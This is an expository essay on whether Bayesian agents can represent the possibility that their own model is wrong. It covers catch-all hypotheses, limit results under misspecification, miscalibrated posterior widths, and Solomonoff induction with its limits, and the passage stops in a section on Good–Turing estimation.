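# Can a Bayesian Agent Represent the Possibility That Its Own Model Is Wrong?

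## What a standard Bayesian agent can and cannot doubt

A Bayesian agent is an idealized reasoner that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule in response to evidence. Statisticians and economists use it to model inference and choice, and many philosophers treat it as the standard of rational belief. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how its observations come about and spreads a total probability of 1 over them. It may be very unsure which hypothesis is true, but it has no standard way to express the possibility that all of them are false. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and, later, AI researchers have been proposing repairs since the 1960s.

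### Belief, evidence and choice

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legal precautions against food poisoning. She orders dishes and tests each one for salmonella with a test strip. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Those are her two hypotheses, and each amounts to a probability distribution over possible test results. A *state* is one complete way things could be, which here means whether the kitchen takes the precautions, together with a sequence of test results.

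Her *prior* is the probability she gives each hypothesis before testing anything, say 50% each. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to what she then observes. Five dishes arrive and all five test positive. The careful kitchen gives that result a probability of 0.01⁵, one in ten billion, and the careless kitchen 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The rule of *conditionalization* tells her to adopt, as her new probability for a hypothesis H, her old probability for H given the evidence E. Bayes' theorem works it out:

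P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

where P(E) adds up likelihood times prior over every hypothesis on the list. The careful kitchen ends at about one in three million, so the inspector should be all but certain that the kitchen is careless.

In the story, however, she realizes that the strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive whatever was in it. The calculation could not have led her to this possibility.

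To act, an agent also needs a *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. The agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

The set of distributions to which an agent gives any belief at all is its *hypothesis class*, or model. When the process that really produces the data is in the class and has positive prior probability, the problem is *realizable*. When it is not in the class, the agent's model is *misspecified*. How badly a wrong distribution does is a matter of degree, and the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also known as relative entropy. For a true distribution p and a candidate q,

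D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log[p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence of q from p is the average amount, per observation, by which q's log-likelihood falls short of p's. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a hypothesis of 50% heads has a divergence of 0.020 (with natural logarithms) and a hypothesis of 80% heads has 0.105, so the log-likelihood of the 80% hypothesis falls behind that of the true distribution about five times as fast. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite when q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p.

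### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage gave the framework its standard form in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition, Savage 1972). It consists of states, consequences and acts, where an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelet in the state where it is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the state where it is rotten. Savage then lays down consistency postulates for preferences between acts. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) states the resulting theorem that a person's preferences satisfy the postulates if and only if there are a unique probability p and a utility u (unique up to the choice of zero and unit) such that the person ranks every act f by its expected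 utility, ∫ u(f) dp.

In Savage's omelet example, a cook doesn't know whether an egg is good or rotten, which gives two possible states. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage replies that there are simply four states instead of two, and the theory applies as before. Any other doubt the cook can put into words can be handled the same way, by dividing the states more finely. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover doubts that nobody has put into words.

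A person who followed the recipe to the end would have to list every possible policy for the rest of their life against every possible state of the world, and choose once. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", since people can't even plan a picnic that way. In practice, they apply the theory to a *small world*, a simplified problem taken from the *grand world* they live in. Savage admits that he can't formulate criteria for choosing the small world.

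Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes Savage as calling it ridiculous to use his theory anywhere but in a small world. That is a little stronger than the original, in which Savage applies the phrase to planning one's whole life in advance, then defends that ideal as the proper subject of his book. Binmore's underlying point still holds. The postulates make sense for someone who has already thought through what she would believe after each thing she might observe. If the world is too big for her to have done that, she has no obvious reason to keep her old conditional probabilities when something happens that she had never examined.

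Savage himself found a subtler way for a small world to go wrong. Seen from the grand world, he notes, a small-world state is really a whole bundle of states, and a small-world consequence is really an act with uncertain results. A man called Jones who buys a convertible doesn't get a fixed amount of enjoyment; he gets something that depends on his health, on inflation and on whether his vacation in the sun comes off. Let g and h be two small-world consequences, with h the better one. Savage shows that the probability Q that Jones's small-world choices reveal for an event B is

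Q(B) = E[(h − g) on B] / E[h − g]

where E is the expectation under Jones's grand-world probabilities and "on B" means that only the states in B count. The revealed probability thus mixes how likely B is with how much the prize is worth if B happens. Suppose Jones thinks inflation and stable prices equally likely, and bets for cash that would be worth half as much to him under inflation. His bets treat inflation as having a probability of 0.25/0.75, or one third. They can satisfy all of the postulates while they do so. Savage calls such a small world a pseudo-microcosm. He thought the danger of being taken in by one remote, but he admitted that he could not check for it without "taking the grand world much too seriously". Consistency inside the model, then, is no evidence that the model fits what lies around it.

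### Three layers of uncertainty

Economists have since distinguished the gap between small world and grand world from more familiar kinds of uncertainty, as Hansen and Marinacci (2016) do in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*. Their 2017 slides, *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, define three kinds of uncertainty, using "model" to mean a single distribution, which the inspector would call one hypothesis. *Risk* is uncertainty within a model, where the agent knows the probabilities but not the outcome. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty across models, where the agent has several and doesn't know how to weight them. *Misspecification* is uncertainty about the models themselves, which may all be flawed in unknown ways. Ambiguity in this sense presupposes that one of the candidate models is right. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model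 Misspecification*, trace that assumption to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1950 and point out that formal decision theory has mostly kept it.

*Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 125 students treated the layers differently. They bet on the color of a card, for 20 euros or nothing. One deck had either of two stated proportions of black cards, with equal chances. Another had one of the same two proportions, but the students didn't know the chances. For a third deck, they knew only that one of the two proportions was at least 50% likely and that some other proportion was possible. On average, the students gave up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid the ambiguity of the unknown chances, and another 5.3% to avoid the possible third proportion. The third deck is a mild case of misspecification, however, because the unknown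 proportion must lie between 0 and 100% black, so a student could have listed all the possibilities.

### Why a prior over models does not help

One might reply to this worry, based on the card deck example, that an agent unsure of its hypothesis class can put a prior over several classes.

Say the classes are M₁, M₂ and so on. The agent gives each class M a probability P(M), and within each class it gives every member θ a probability P(θ | M). Multiplying the two yields a weight P(M) · P(θ | M) for every distribution in any of the classes, and these weights add up to 1. That is simply a prior over one larger class. For predictions the agent uses the mixture

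p(E) = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ(E)

with wᵢ the weight of distribution pᵢ, and a mixture of distributions is again a distribution. The agent has a bigger model than before. It still gives a probability of exactly zero to the truth lying outside it.

Suppose an agent begins with two hypotheses about a coin's chance of heads, 50% and 80%, and then, to be open-minded, spreads its prior evenly over all chances from 0 to 100%. The coin in fact strictly alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After 1,000 tosses, the agent gives heads a probability of 50% on the next toss, when heads is certain. It is also confident that the coin is close to fair, with nearly all of its belief within a few percentage points of 50%. It never saw anything it had given probability zero, so nothing alerted it to the error. Widening the prior did not let the agent doubt that the tosses were independent, because they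 are independent under every hypothesis it considered.

*Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021) concedes that the distinction between ambiguity and misspecification "may appear artificial". This is partly right, because any particular misspecification becomes ambiguity once the agent lists the missing hypothesis, but someone still has to list it. Hansen and Marinacci pointed out in 2016 that someone with precise information about what is wrong with a model would just fix it, while allowing for too many possible errors gives little useful guidance for the decision.

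### Cromwell's rule and the catch-all

The agent might avoid the trouble with zeros by never assigning a prior of zero to a hypothesis that could be true. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. As Wenmackers and Romeijn put it, an agent should reserve prior probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, while any positive prior can recover. Had the coin agent given strict alternation a prior of one in a million, it would have put that hypothesis at about 80% after 20 tosses.

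The rule is sound advice for hypotheses on the agent's list, but the agent can't assign a small positive probability to a hypothesis nobody has stated. Wenmackers and Romeijn observe that the prior and posterior of such a theory don't appear in the agent's probability function, which in effect sets both to zero.

The next idea is to add a hypothesis that covers everything else. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this "none of the above" option in 1970 and called it the catch-all hypothesis. He saw it as a way for a scientist to be open-minded and still reason with probabilities. Savage had already proposed completing any list of hypotheses with a catch-all, "something else", in a discussion printed in 1962 and reproduced in Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. The statistician George Barnard asked him for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody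 knows this probability, and Savage had conceded before the question that it would be "particularly vague".

Titelbaum (2024) explains that, in an ordinary case, the content of a hypothesis can fix its likelihood, because the hypothesis entails the result, rules it out, or assigns it a definite chance. "None of the above" has no such content. Its likelihood would have to be an average over all the unstated hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is. The agent can't calculate that average because it has neither the hypotheses nor their probabilities.

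The missing number matters a great deal. Give two stated hypotheses priors of 0.45 each and the catch-all 0.10, and let the stated ones have likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.002 on some evidence. The posteriors then depend on what one assumes for the catch-all:

| Likelihood assumed for the catch-all | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 33.1% | 66.2% | 0.7% |
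| 0.0135 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 7.9% | 88.1% |

With the same priors and evidence, the agent can be either almost sure that one of its two stated hypotheses is true or fairly sure that both are false, and nothing about those hypotheses determines which.

Lindley, who took part in the same discussion, thought the problem was a distraction. He said that a posterior gives only the probabilities of the hypotheses suggested so far, relative to one another, and that if someone comes up with a brilliant new one tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in." The table supports him on one point. The second hypothesis is twice as probable as the first in every row, so the catch-all doesn't affect comparisons between stated hypotheses. Barnard answered that likelihoods alone already give such comparisons (with equal priors, they do). Probability was supposed to add the odds on a hypothesis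 against everything else, and those odds require the catch-all. I. J. Good, another statistician in the room, suggested a conditional bet, which is off if none of the listed hypotheses is true. Barnard replied that this isn't what one wants, and he seems right for an agent that has to act. The inspector can't arrange for her decision about the restaurant to be void if the strips turn out to be dirty.

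Leaving the remainder out of the sum can also cause a large error when its prior is small. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008) discusses the assumption behind this omission, that whoever has roughly the right prior for all of a theory's rivals will have roughly the right likelihood for them too. The assumption fails in the inspector's case. If contaminated strips have a prior of 1% and the rest is split evenly between the two kitchens, omitting the strips understates the combined prior of the careful kitchen's rivals by about 2%, but their likelihood by a factor of about sixty. With the strips included, five positives out of five make contamination 98% probable.

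Shimony saw at least part of the difficulty, and according to Wenmackers and Romeijn he advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior at all. That is honest, but it also leaves the stated hypotheses without definite probabilities. They also report that in 1992 the philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking its prior from what is left there. Earman was not satisfied with this picture. Later theories get smaller and smaller priors just because they come later, and scientific revolutions don't look much like transfers of probability set aside for unknown theories.

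### What free information is worth, by the agent's own lights

A defender of the standard agent can fall back on learning. Whatever is wrong with the model, surely it does no harm to collect more evidence and let Bayes' rule work. Good proved a theorem in 1967 that seems to say so. As Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets it out, the agent has credences p and a finite set S of acts, and it will learn which one of several mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive propositions E is true. Write E_p(f) for the expected utility of act f under p. Then

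Σ p(E) · max E_p(·|E)(f) ≥ max E_p(f)

with each maximum taken over the acts f in S and the sum over the propositions E. On the left, the agent learns first and then picks the best act for what it has learned; on the right, it picks now. The proof takes a line. The act that is best now remains available after every E, so choosing afresh each time can't do worse on average than sticking to it.

The theorem requires information to be free, meaning that getting it changes neither the available acts nor the utilities. It also requires the agent to maximize expected utility and to be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns. Neth stresses this certainty because, if the agent gives any positive probability to updating in some other way, there are situations in which it should turn down free information. The theorem matters beyond statistics because one argument for machines that let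 people switch them off treats a person's decision as free information.

The most important limitation here is that every expectation in the formula uses the agent's own p. Before her first dish, the inspector is at 50–50. If closing a careless kitchen is worth 10, closing a careful one −20, and leaving the place open 0, then closing has an expected utility of −5, so without a test she leaves it open. With one free test, she would close on a positive result and otherwise leave the place open. She calculates that this plan is worth 0.9, so she should test. If the strips are contaminated, however, every test comes out positive and she closes every restaurant she visits. When half of them are in fact careful, the plan is worth −5. She loses by testing, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only that she cannot *expect* to lose under her own p.

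### Three different doubts

The inspector could be wrong in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Her prior weights may be wrong even though one of her two hypotheses describes the kitchen she is sitting in. Perhaps nine in ten kitchens on that street are careless, and 50–50 was a poor starting point. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, classify this doubt as ambiguity about the prior and distinguish it from doubt about the likelihoods themselves. Bayes' rule works rather well here, as long as no weight is zero and the data keep coming. When data are scarce, the agent can use a set of priors instead of one.

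The truth may also lie outside her class of hypotheses. Infections might come in batches, with one bad chicken spoiling four dishes. Then "1% for each dish" and "20% for each dish" are both wrong, because both assume that dishes are independent. She may know that independence is a simplification and use it because she has nothing better. She can state this doubt in words, but no probability in her model corresponds to it, and observing more dishes will only make her surer of whichever wrong hypothesis fits less badly.

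Before she thought of contaminated strips, she had no opinion about them at all, not even that they were improbable. Decision theorists call this condition *unawareness*. A catch-all hypothesis would have reserved some probability for contamination once she thought of it, but it wouldn't have made her think of it. Even under the hypothesis that won, five positives out of five had a probability of only 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125. If any of her numbers could have prompted her to think of contamination, it was this one. But conditionalization doesn't take its size into account, because only the ratio between the likelihoods affects the posterior. Dividing both likelihoods by a thousand would leave her with the same beliefs.

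## Learning from a wrong model: limit results from 1962

The inspector reached her mistaken certainty after only five dishes. Mathematicians have shown that what happens to an agent that goes on observing forever depends on whether the true process is in its hypothesis class.

### When the class contains the truth

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the encouraging result in 1962, in a five-page paper, parts of which Parmigiani (2012) reproduces in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*. Let P be the agent's overall distribution over infinite sequences of observations, that is, the mixture of all its hypotheses, and let Q be the true distribution. The theorem has one main condition, *absolute continuity*: every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q,

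sup |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0

where the supremum runs over all events A in the future after the n-th observation. The agent's forecasts *merge* with the truth, and they do so for all future events at once, including events about the whole infinite sequence.

A realizable problem meets the condition automatically. If the truth has prior weight w, then P gives any data at least w times the probability that Q gives them, so the ratio Q/P can never exceed 1/w. The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* shows that this ratio settles to a positive limit. Once the ratio is nearly constant, P and Q must give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next. If an agent gives the truth a prior of one in a million, its log-likelihood can never fall more than 13.8 behind the true distribution's. An agent certain that a coin is fair, when it actually lands heads 60% of the time,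 typically falls that far behind in about 690 tosses and keeps falling further behind.

Without the condition, opinions may never merge. *Understanding the merging of opinions*, an introduction to the theorem, gives the example of Ann, who is certain that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, and Bob, who is certain that it is fair. They can watch the same tosses forever without their opinions getting any closer, because each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects.

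The condition is also a little stricter than learning requires. An agent that spreads its prior smoothly over all chances of heads gives probability zero to any single value, so the theorem doesn't cover a coin with a fixed chance of 65%. QuantEcon simulates two such agents, whose initial forecasts of heads are 11% and 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts are about 64% and 65%. A different theorem, discussed below, explains why these agents still learn.

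Blackwell and Dubins described merging as a result about two people. If both give positive probability to exactly the same events, each is certain that their opinions will become and remain close. But they are certain only under their own probabilities, and two people who use the same class of models can share its mistakes. Suppose a colleague of the inspector begins 90% confident that the kitchen is careful. After five positive strips, the colleague gives that hypothesis about one chance in 356,000. The two now agree almost perfectly, but if the strips are contaminated, their agreement does not depend on how careful the kitchen is.

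### When it does not

Four years later, Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set called the asymptotic carrier. It consists of the members of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, among those that the prior doesn't exclude, and may contain more than one member.

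The reason is easiest to see with two hypotheses, q₁ and q₂, and independent observations from a true distribution p. The log of the likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per observation:

log [q₁(x₁, …, xₙ) / q₂(x₁, …, xₙ)] = Σ log [q₁(xᵢ) / q₂(xᵢ)]

By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expectation under p, which is D(p ‖ q₂) − D(p ‖ q₁). If q₁ is closer to p, this difference is positive, and the odds on q₁ grow roughly like e raised to n times the difference. The prior odds are a fixed factor, so this growth eventually outweighs them.

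In the earlier example of a 60% coin, the hypotheses of 50% and 80% heads had divergences of 0.020 and 0.105. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the likelihood ratio favors the 50% hypothesis by about 4,700 to 1, and after 200 tosses with 120 heads, the ratio is about 22 million to 1. The 50% hypothesis is still wrong by ten percentage points. The ratio would grow just as fast if both divergences were larger by the same amount.

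Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the KL-nearest member can depend heavily on rare observations, because the log-likelihood of a hypothesis falls without limit as the probability it assigned to an actual observation approaches zero.

Suppose days are dry 50% of the time, rainy 49% and flooded 1%. One hypothesis has dry and rainy days at almost exactly 50% each and floods at one in a trillion. Another has 75% dry, 24% rainy and 1% flooded. The first has a divergence of 0.22 and the second 0.15, so the agent becomes certain of the second. That is fine for someone building a dam, but the first would have been much better for someone who only wants to know whether to carry an umbrella.

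The sketch above assumes a short list of hypotheses and independent data that the agent's acts don't affect. An agent whose acts select its data needs a different analysis. For classes with infinitely many parameters, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the KL-nearest points, but under stronger conditions than a correct model requires. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a fairly simple regression problem where concentration fails.

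### Two hypotheses, equally wrong

Now let the coin be fair, and let the agent allow only two chances of heads, 1/4 and 3/4, with a prior of 50% each. Both have a divergence of 0.144 from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 3/4 by 3, and each tail multiplies them by 1/3, so after any number of tosses the odds are

3^(heads − tails)

In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8. With 54 heads and 46 tails, the agent gives odds of 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1, in favor of a false hypothesis.

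More tosses make this worse, because the typical gap grows with the square root of their number. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the agent is at least 98.8% sure of one hypothesis or the other. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is 98%. The agent also never settles on one hypothesis, because the gap is a random walk that keeps returning to zero. Each time it does, the agent is back at 50–50, and it later becomes nearly certain again, sometimes of the opposite hypothesis. Berk had already shown by an example that the posterior need not converge when the carrier has several members.

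Before the first toss, this agent's forecast was perfect, because its two errors canceled and it gave heads a probability of exactly 50%. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) shows the same problem with two bell curves, centered at −1 and +1. The data come from an equal mixture of the two, but the agent thinks that one of them generates everything. That agent too starts with exactly the right predictions, which get worse as it learns from the data.

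If the coin's probability of heads really had to be 1/4 or 3/4, the agent would be right to give odds of 6,561 to 1 in favor of 3/4 after seeing 54 heads. But both hypotheses fit the data badly. Even the better one, 3/4, gives exactly 54 heads a probability of less than three in a million, compared with about 6% for a fair coin.

*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) considers broader hypotheses, "biased toward heads" and "biased toward tails", each covering a range of possible chances of heads. Autzen argues that an agent facing two equally false models should end up near 50–50, or at least should not become confident in either. Bayes' rule meets neither standard. If the ranges extend to 1/2, the posterior on heads-bias is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 in the long run. If they stop short of 1/2, it ends up near 0 or near 1, with equal probability.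 In the first case, the agent could at least detect the problem by checking the posterior for the chance of heads, which concentrates around 1/2. In the second, that posterior cannot concentrate there because the agent has ruled out 1/2 and nearby values.

Autzen agrees that when one model is nearer the truth, it wins in the end, but even without an exact tie this can take a long time. If the coin lands heads 50.5% of the time, 3/4 is the nearer of the two original hypotheses, yet after 10,000 tosses there is still about a 15% chance that the agent is at least 98.8% sure of 1/4. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2024) document similar overconfidence with real data in two prominent applications, in economics and neuroscience. They note that posterior probabilities often concentrate on one model when measures of fit or forecasting ability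 don't strongly favor any model, and that a moderate change in the sample can easily shift them to another.

### A sequence with no nearest hypothesis

So far there has always been some fixed distribution for the data to average toward. The world need not provide one. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a sequence in blocks of doubling length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. The agent thinks it is watching an ordinary coin with an unknown chance of heads, and starts with all chances equally likely. Its forecast then follows Laplace's rule of succession:

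P(next toss is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

At the end of each block it gives the following forecasts:

| Tosses so far | Heads so far | Forecast for heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 = 66.7% | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 40.0% | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 6/9 = 66.7% | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 = 35.3% | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 22/33 = 66.7% | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 22/65 = 33.8% | 64 heads |

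The forecast is exactly 2/3 after every block of heads and approaches 1/3 after every block of tails. It never converges, because this sequence has no long-run frequency of heads. The strictly alternating coin of the previous section does have one, and the same agent's forecast converged to it.

As a block of heads goes on, the agent's probability for heads climbs from about 1/3 to 2/3, so it favors tails for only about the first third of the block. Still, someone who guessed that each toss would repeat the last one would be wrong only nine times in the first 1,023 tosses, against roughly 340 for the agent.

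The agent's confidence is more troubling, because it grows even as the estimate changes sharply. After 1,023 tosses, the agent's posterior for the chance of heads centers on 33.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. After another 1,024 tosses, all heads, it centers on 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. The estimate has moved by more than twenty times the earlier standard deviation.

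### The wrong width

Even when a unique nearest member exists and the posterior concentrates on it, the posterior's spread can be a misleading measure of error. The *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* (the one that applies to QuantEcon's two agents) links spread to real error when the class is correct and well-behaved. For large samples, the posterior is then approximately normal around the best-fitting parameter value, and its width matches how much that value would vary from one sample to another. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true value in about 95% of samples.

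Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what remains of this when the class is wrong. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution, and it still centers on a good estimate of the KL-nearest value. For a single parameter, however, there are now two different variances:

posterior variance ≈ 1 / (nV)

variance of the estimate across samples ≈ J / (nV²)

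V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, and J is the variance of the slope of one observation's log-likelihood at the same point. J equals V and the two formulas agree when the model class is correct, but J can be larger or smaller than V when the class is wrong.

Their example is an agent that estimates a mean and assumes the observations are normal with variance 1, when the true variance is σ². Then V = 1 and J = σ². The agent's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time, and if σ is 10, about 16%. If σ is 1/2, the interval is wider than necessary and almost always contains the true mean. More data don't help, since both widths shrink at the same rate.

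Correlated data produce the same error. Suppose the inspector now estimates a kitchen's infection rate, and dishes come in batches of four that are either all infected or all clean. She treats the dishes as independent, so she counts every batch four times. Her posterior is half as wide as it should be, so her 95% intervals again contain the true rate only about 67% of the time.

A narrow posterior shows that the data strongly favor some members of the class over the rest, but not that those members are close to the truth, or even that the agent has located the nearest one as precisely as it thinks. In the second example in *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises*, an agent assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 2. As observations accumulate, the agent becomes certain of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the sample variance converges to 2. It could discover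 the mistake by calculating the sample variance, but its posterior depends on the data only through their number and average, so their spread doesn't affect it.

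## Priors that leave room for the unforeseen, from 1964

The coin agents of the last two sections went wrong because they considered only coins with a fixed chance of heads, so they had no hypothesis for strict alternation or doubling blocks. One response is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it leaves out almost nothing. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff took this approach about as far as it can go.

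### A prior over everything a program can predict

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed setting prior probabilities by the length of computer programs. The computer is a universal Turing machine, an idealized machine with unlimited memory that can run any program. Feed it random bits, one coin flip each. The probability that it prints a sequence beginning with x is

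M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the contribution. To forecast heads after x, the agent divides M(x followed by heads) by M(x).

This is almost the same as an ordinary Bayesian mixture, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). The mixture includes every distribution ν that a program can compute, with a prior of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Every computable distribution therefore has a prior above zero, and simpler ones have higher priors.

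Solomonoff's paper contained few rigorous results, but later work supplied strong ones. If the true process is computable, the problem is realizable, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and the forecasts merge with the truth. The predictor's total error is also bounded. If a 100-bit program prints the sequence of doubling blocks, the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69, over infinitely many tosses. For the agent that thinks it is watching an ordinary coin, the same total grows by about 0.46 per toss forever.

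Rathmanner and Hutter also think this prior solves the problem of new theories. Any reasonable hypothesis is already in the class, so when someone thinks of one, it receives the prior it should have had all along. This answers Earman's complaint about theories "shaven off" from a catch-all, because a theory's prior now depends on its simplicity, not on when it was proposed.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

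A year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no such method could be usable. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the argument in *Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a predictor is computable and eventually learns every computable sequence. A program can then generate a sequence of coin tosses by running the predictor before each toss and choosing whichever outcome it gives a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable because a program generated it, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

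Against the agent that follows Laplace's rule, this procedure picks whichever outcome the agent considers less likely, and heads when there is a tie. The agent starts at 50%, so the first toss is heads. It then gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the second toss is tails, which brings it back to 50%. The tosses keep alternating, as they did with the coin that defeated this agent earlier. The agent loses at least one bit of log-likelihood per toss relative to a simple program that predicts the alternation. A cleverer computable agent would predict this sequence, but the procedure would generate a different one that defeats it.

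Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so it must itself be uncomputable. Some programs run forever without producing their next prediction, and no general procedure can identify them all. In the early 1970s, the mathematician Leonid Levin therefore widened the class to include programs that may stop producing predictions, so their probabilities can add up to less than 1. A program can list this wider class and approximate M(x) increasingly well from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such values, and Sterkenburg shows that this ratio can't be approximated from below. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right forecast, but it never indicates how close they are.

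In a 2009 abstract collected in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that his prior's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". The calculation can be cut off after a fixed number of steps, but the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. The choice of universal machine matters too. If a 1,000-bit program translates between two machines, their priors for a hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to about 2^1000. With enough data, the ideal predictor's forecasts of a computable process converge whichever machine it uses. However, Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that no computable approximation shares this long-run behavior. Defenders can appeal to convergence to play down the choice of machine, or to approximation to play down the incomputability, but they can't do both for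 the same predictor.

### Agents that predict one another

A wide class is especially hard to get when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays the best response to its beliefs. If every prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do, play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the priors a *grain of truth*. It is the realizability assumption applied to games, where it can contradict itself because a player's best response may be a strategy that the other players' priors leave out.

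*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. At first, the class contains only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other defects, and defect from then on". The best response to any prior over these strategies is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect, which is also a strategy of this form. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

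Their solution gives every program access to a *reflective oracle*, which answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold. A program can query the oracle about itself, so it could find out which of its two outputs is more likely and then produce the other. In that case the oracle answers at random, half the time each way, and the program produces each output half the time. The class of programs with access to such an oracle contains all computable strategies and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. The oracle is uncomputable, though a program can approximate it in the limit. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) report that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supply a corrected one.

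Even a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play if the agents also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Each could win every round by changing its play. But each has a prior on which any deviation will very likely lead to zero reward forever, so neither deviates or gets the evidence that would correct it. Leike and colleagues propose *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The agents then explore enough to approach equilibrium, but they no longer simply maximize expected utility.

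### Reserving probability for new kinds

A more modest approach sets aside some probability for kinds of thing that the agent has never seen. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the war. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

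Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 beetles, 12 of which are the only ones of their species in the catch. If we set aside each beetle in turn and compare it with the other 99, its species is new in 12 of the 100 cases. The estimated chance that the next beetle will belong to a new species is therefore 12%.

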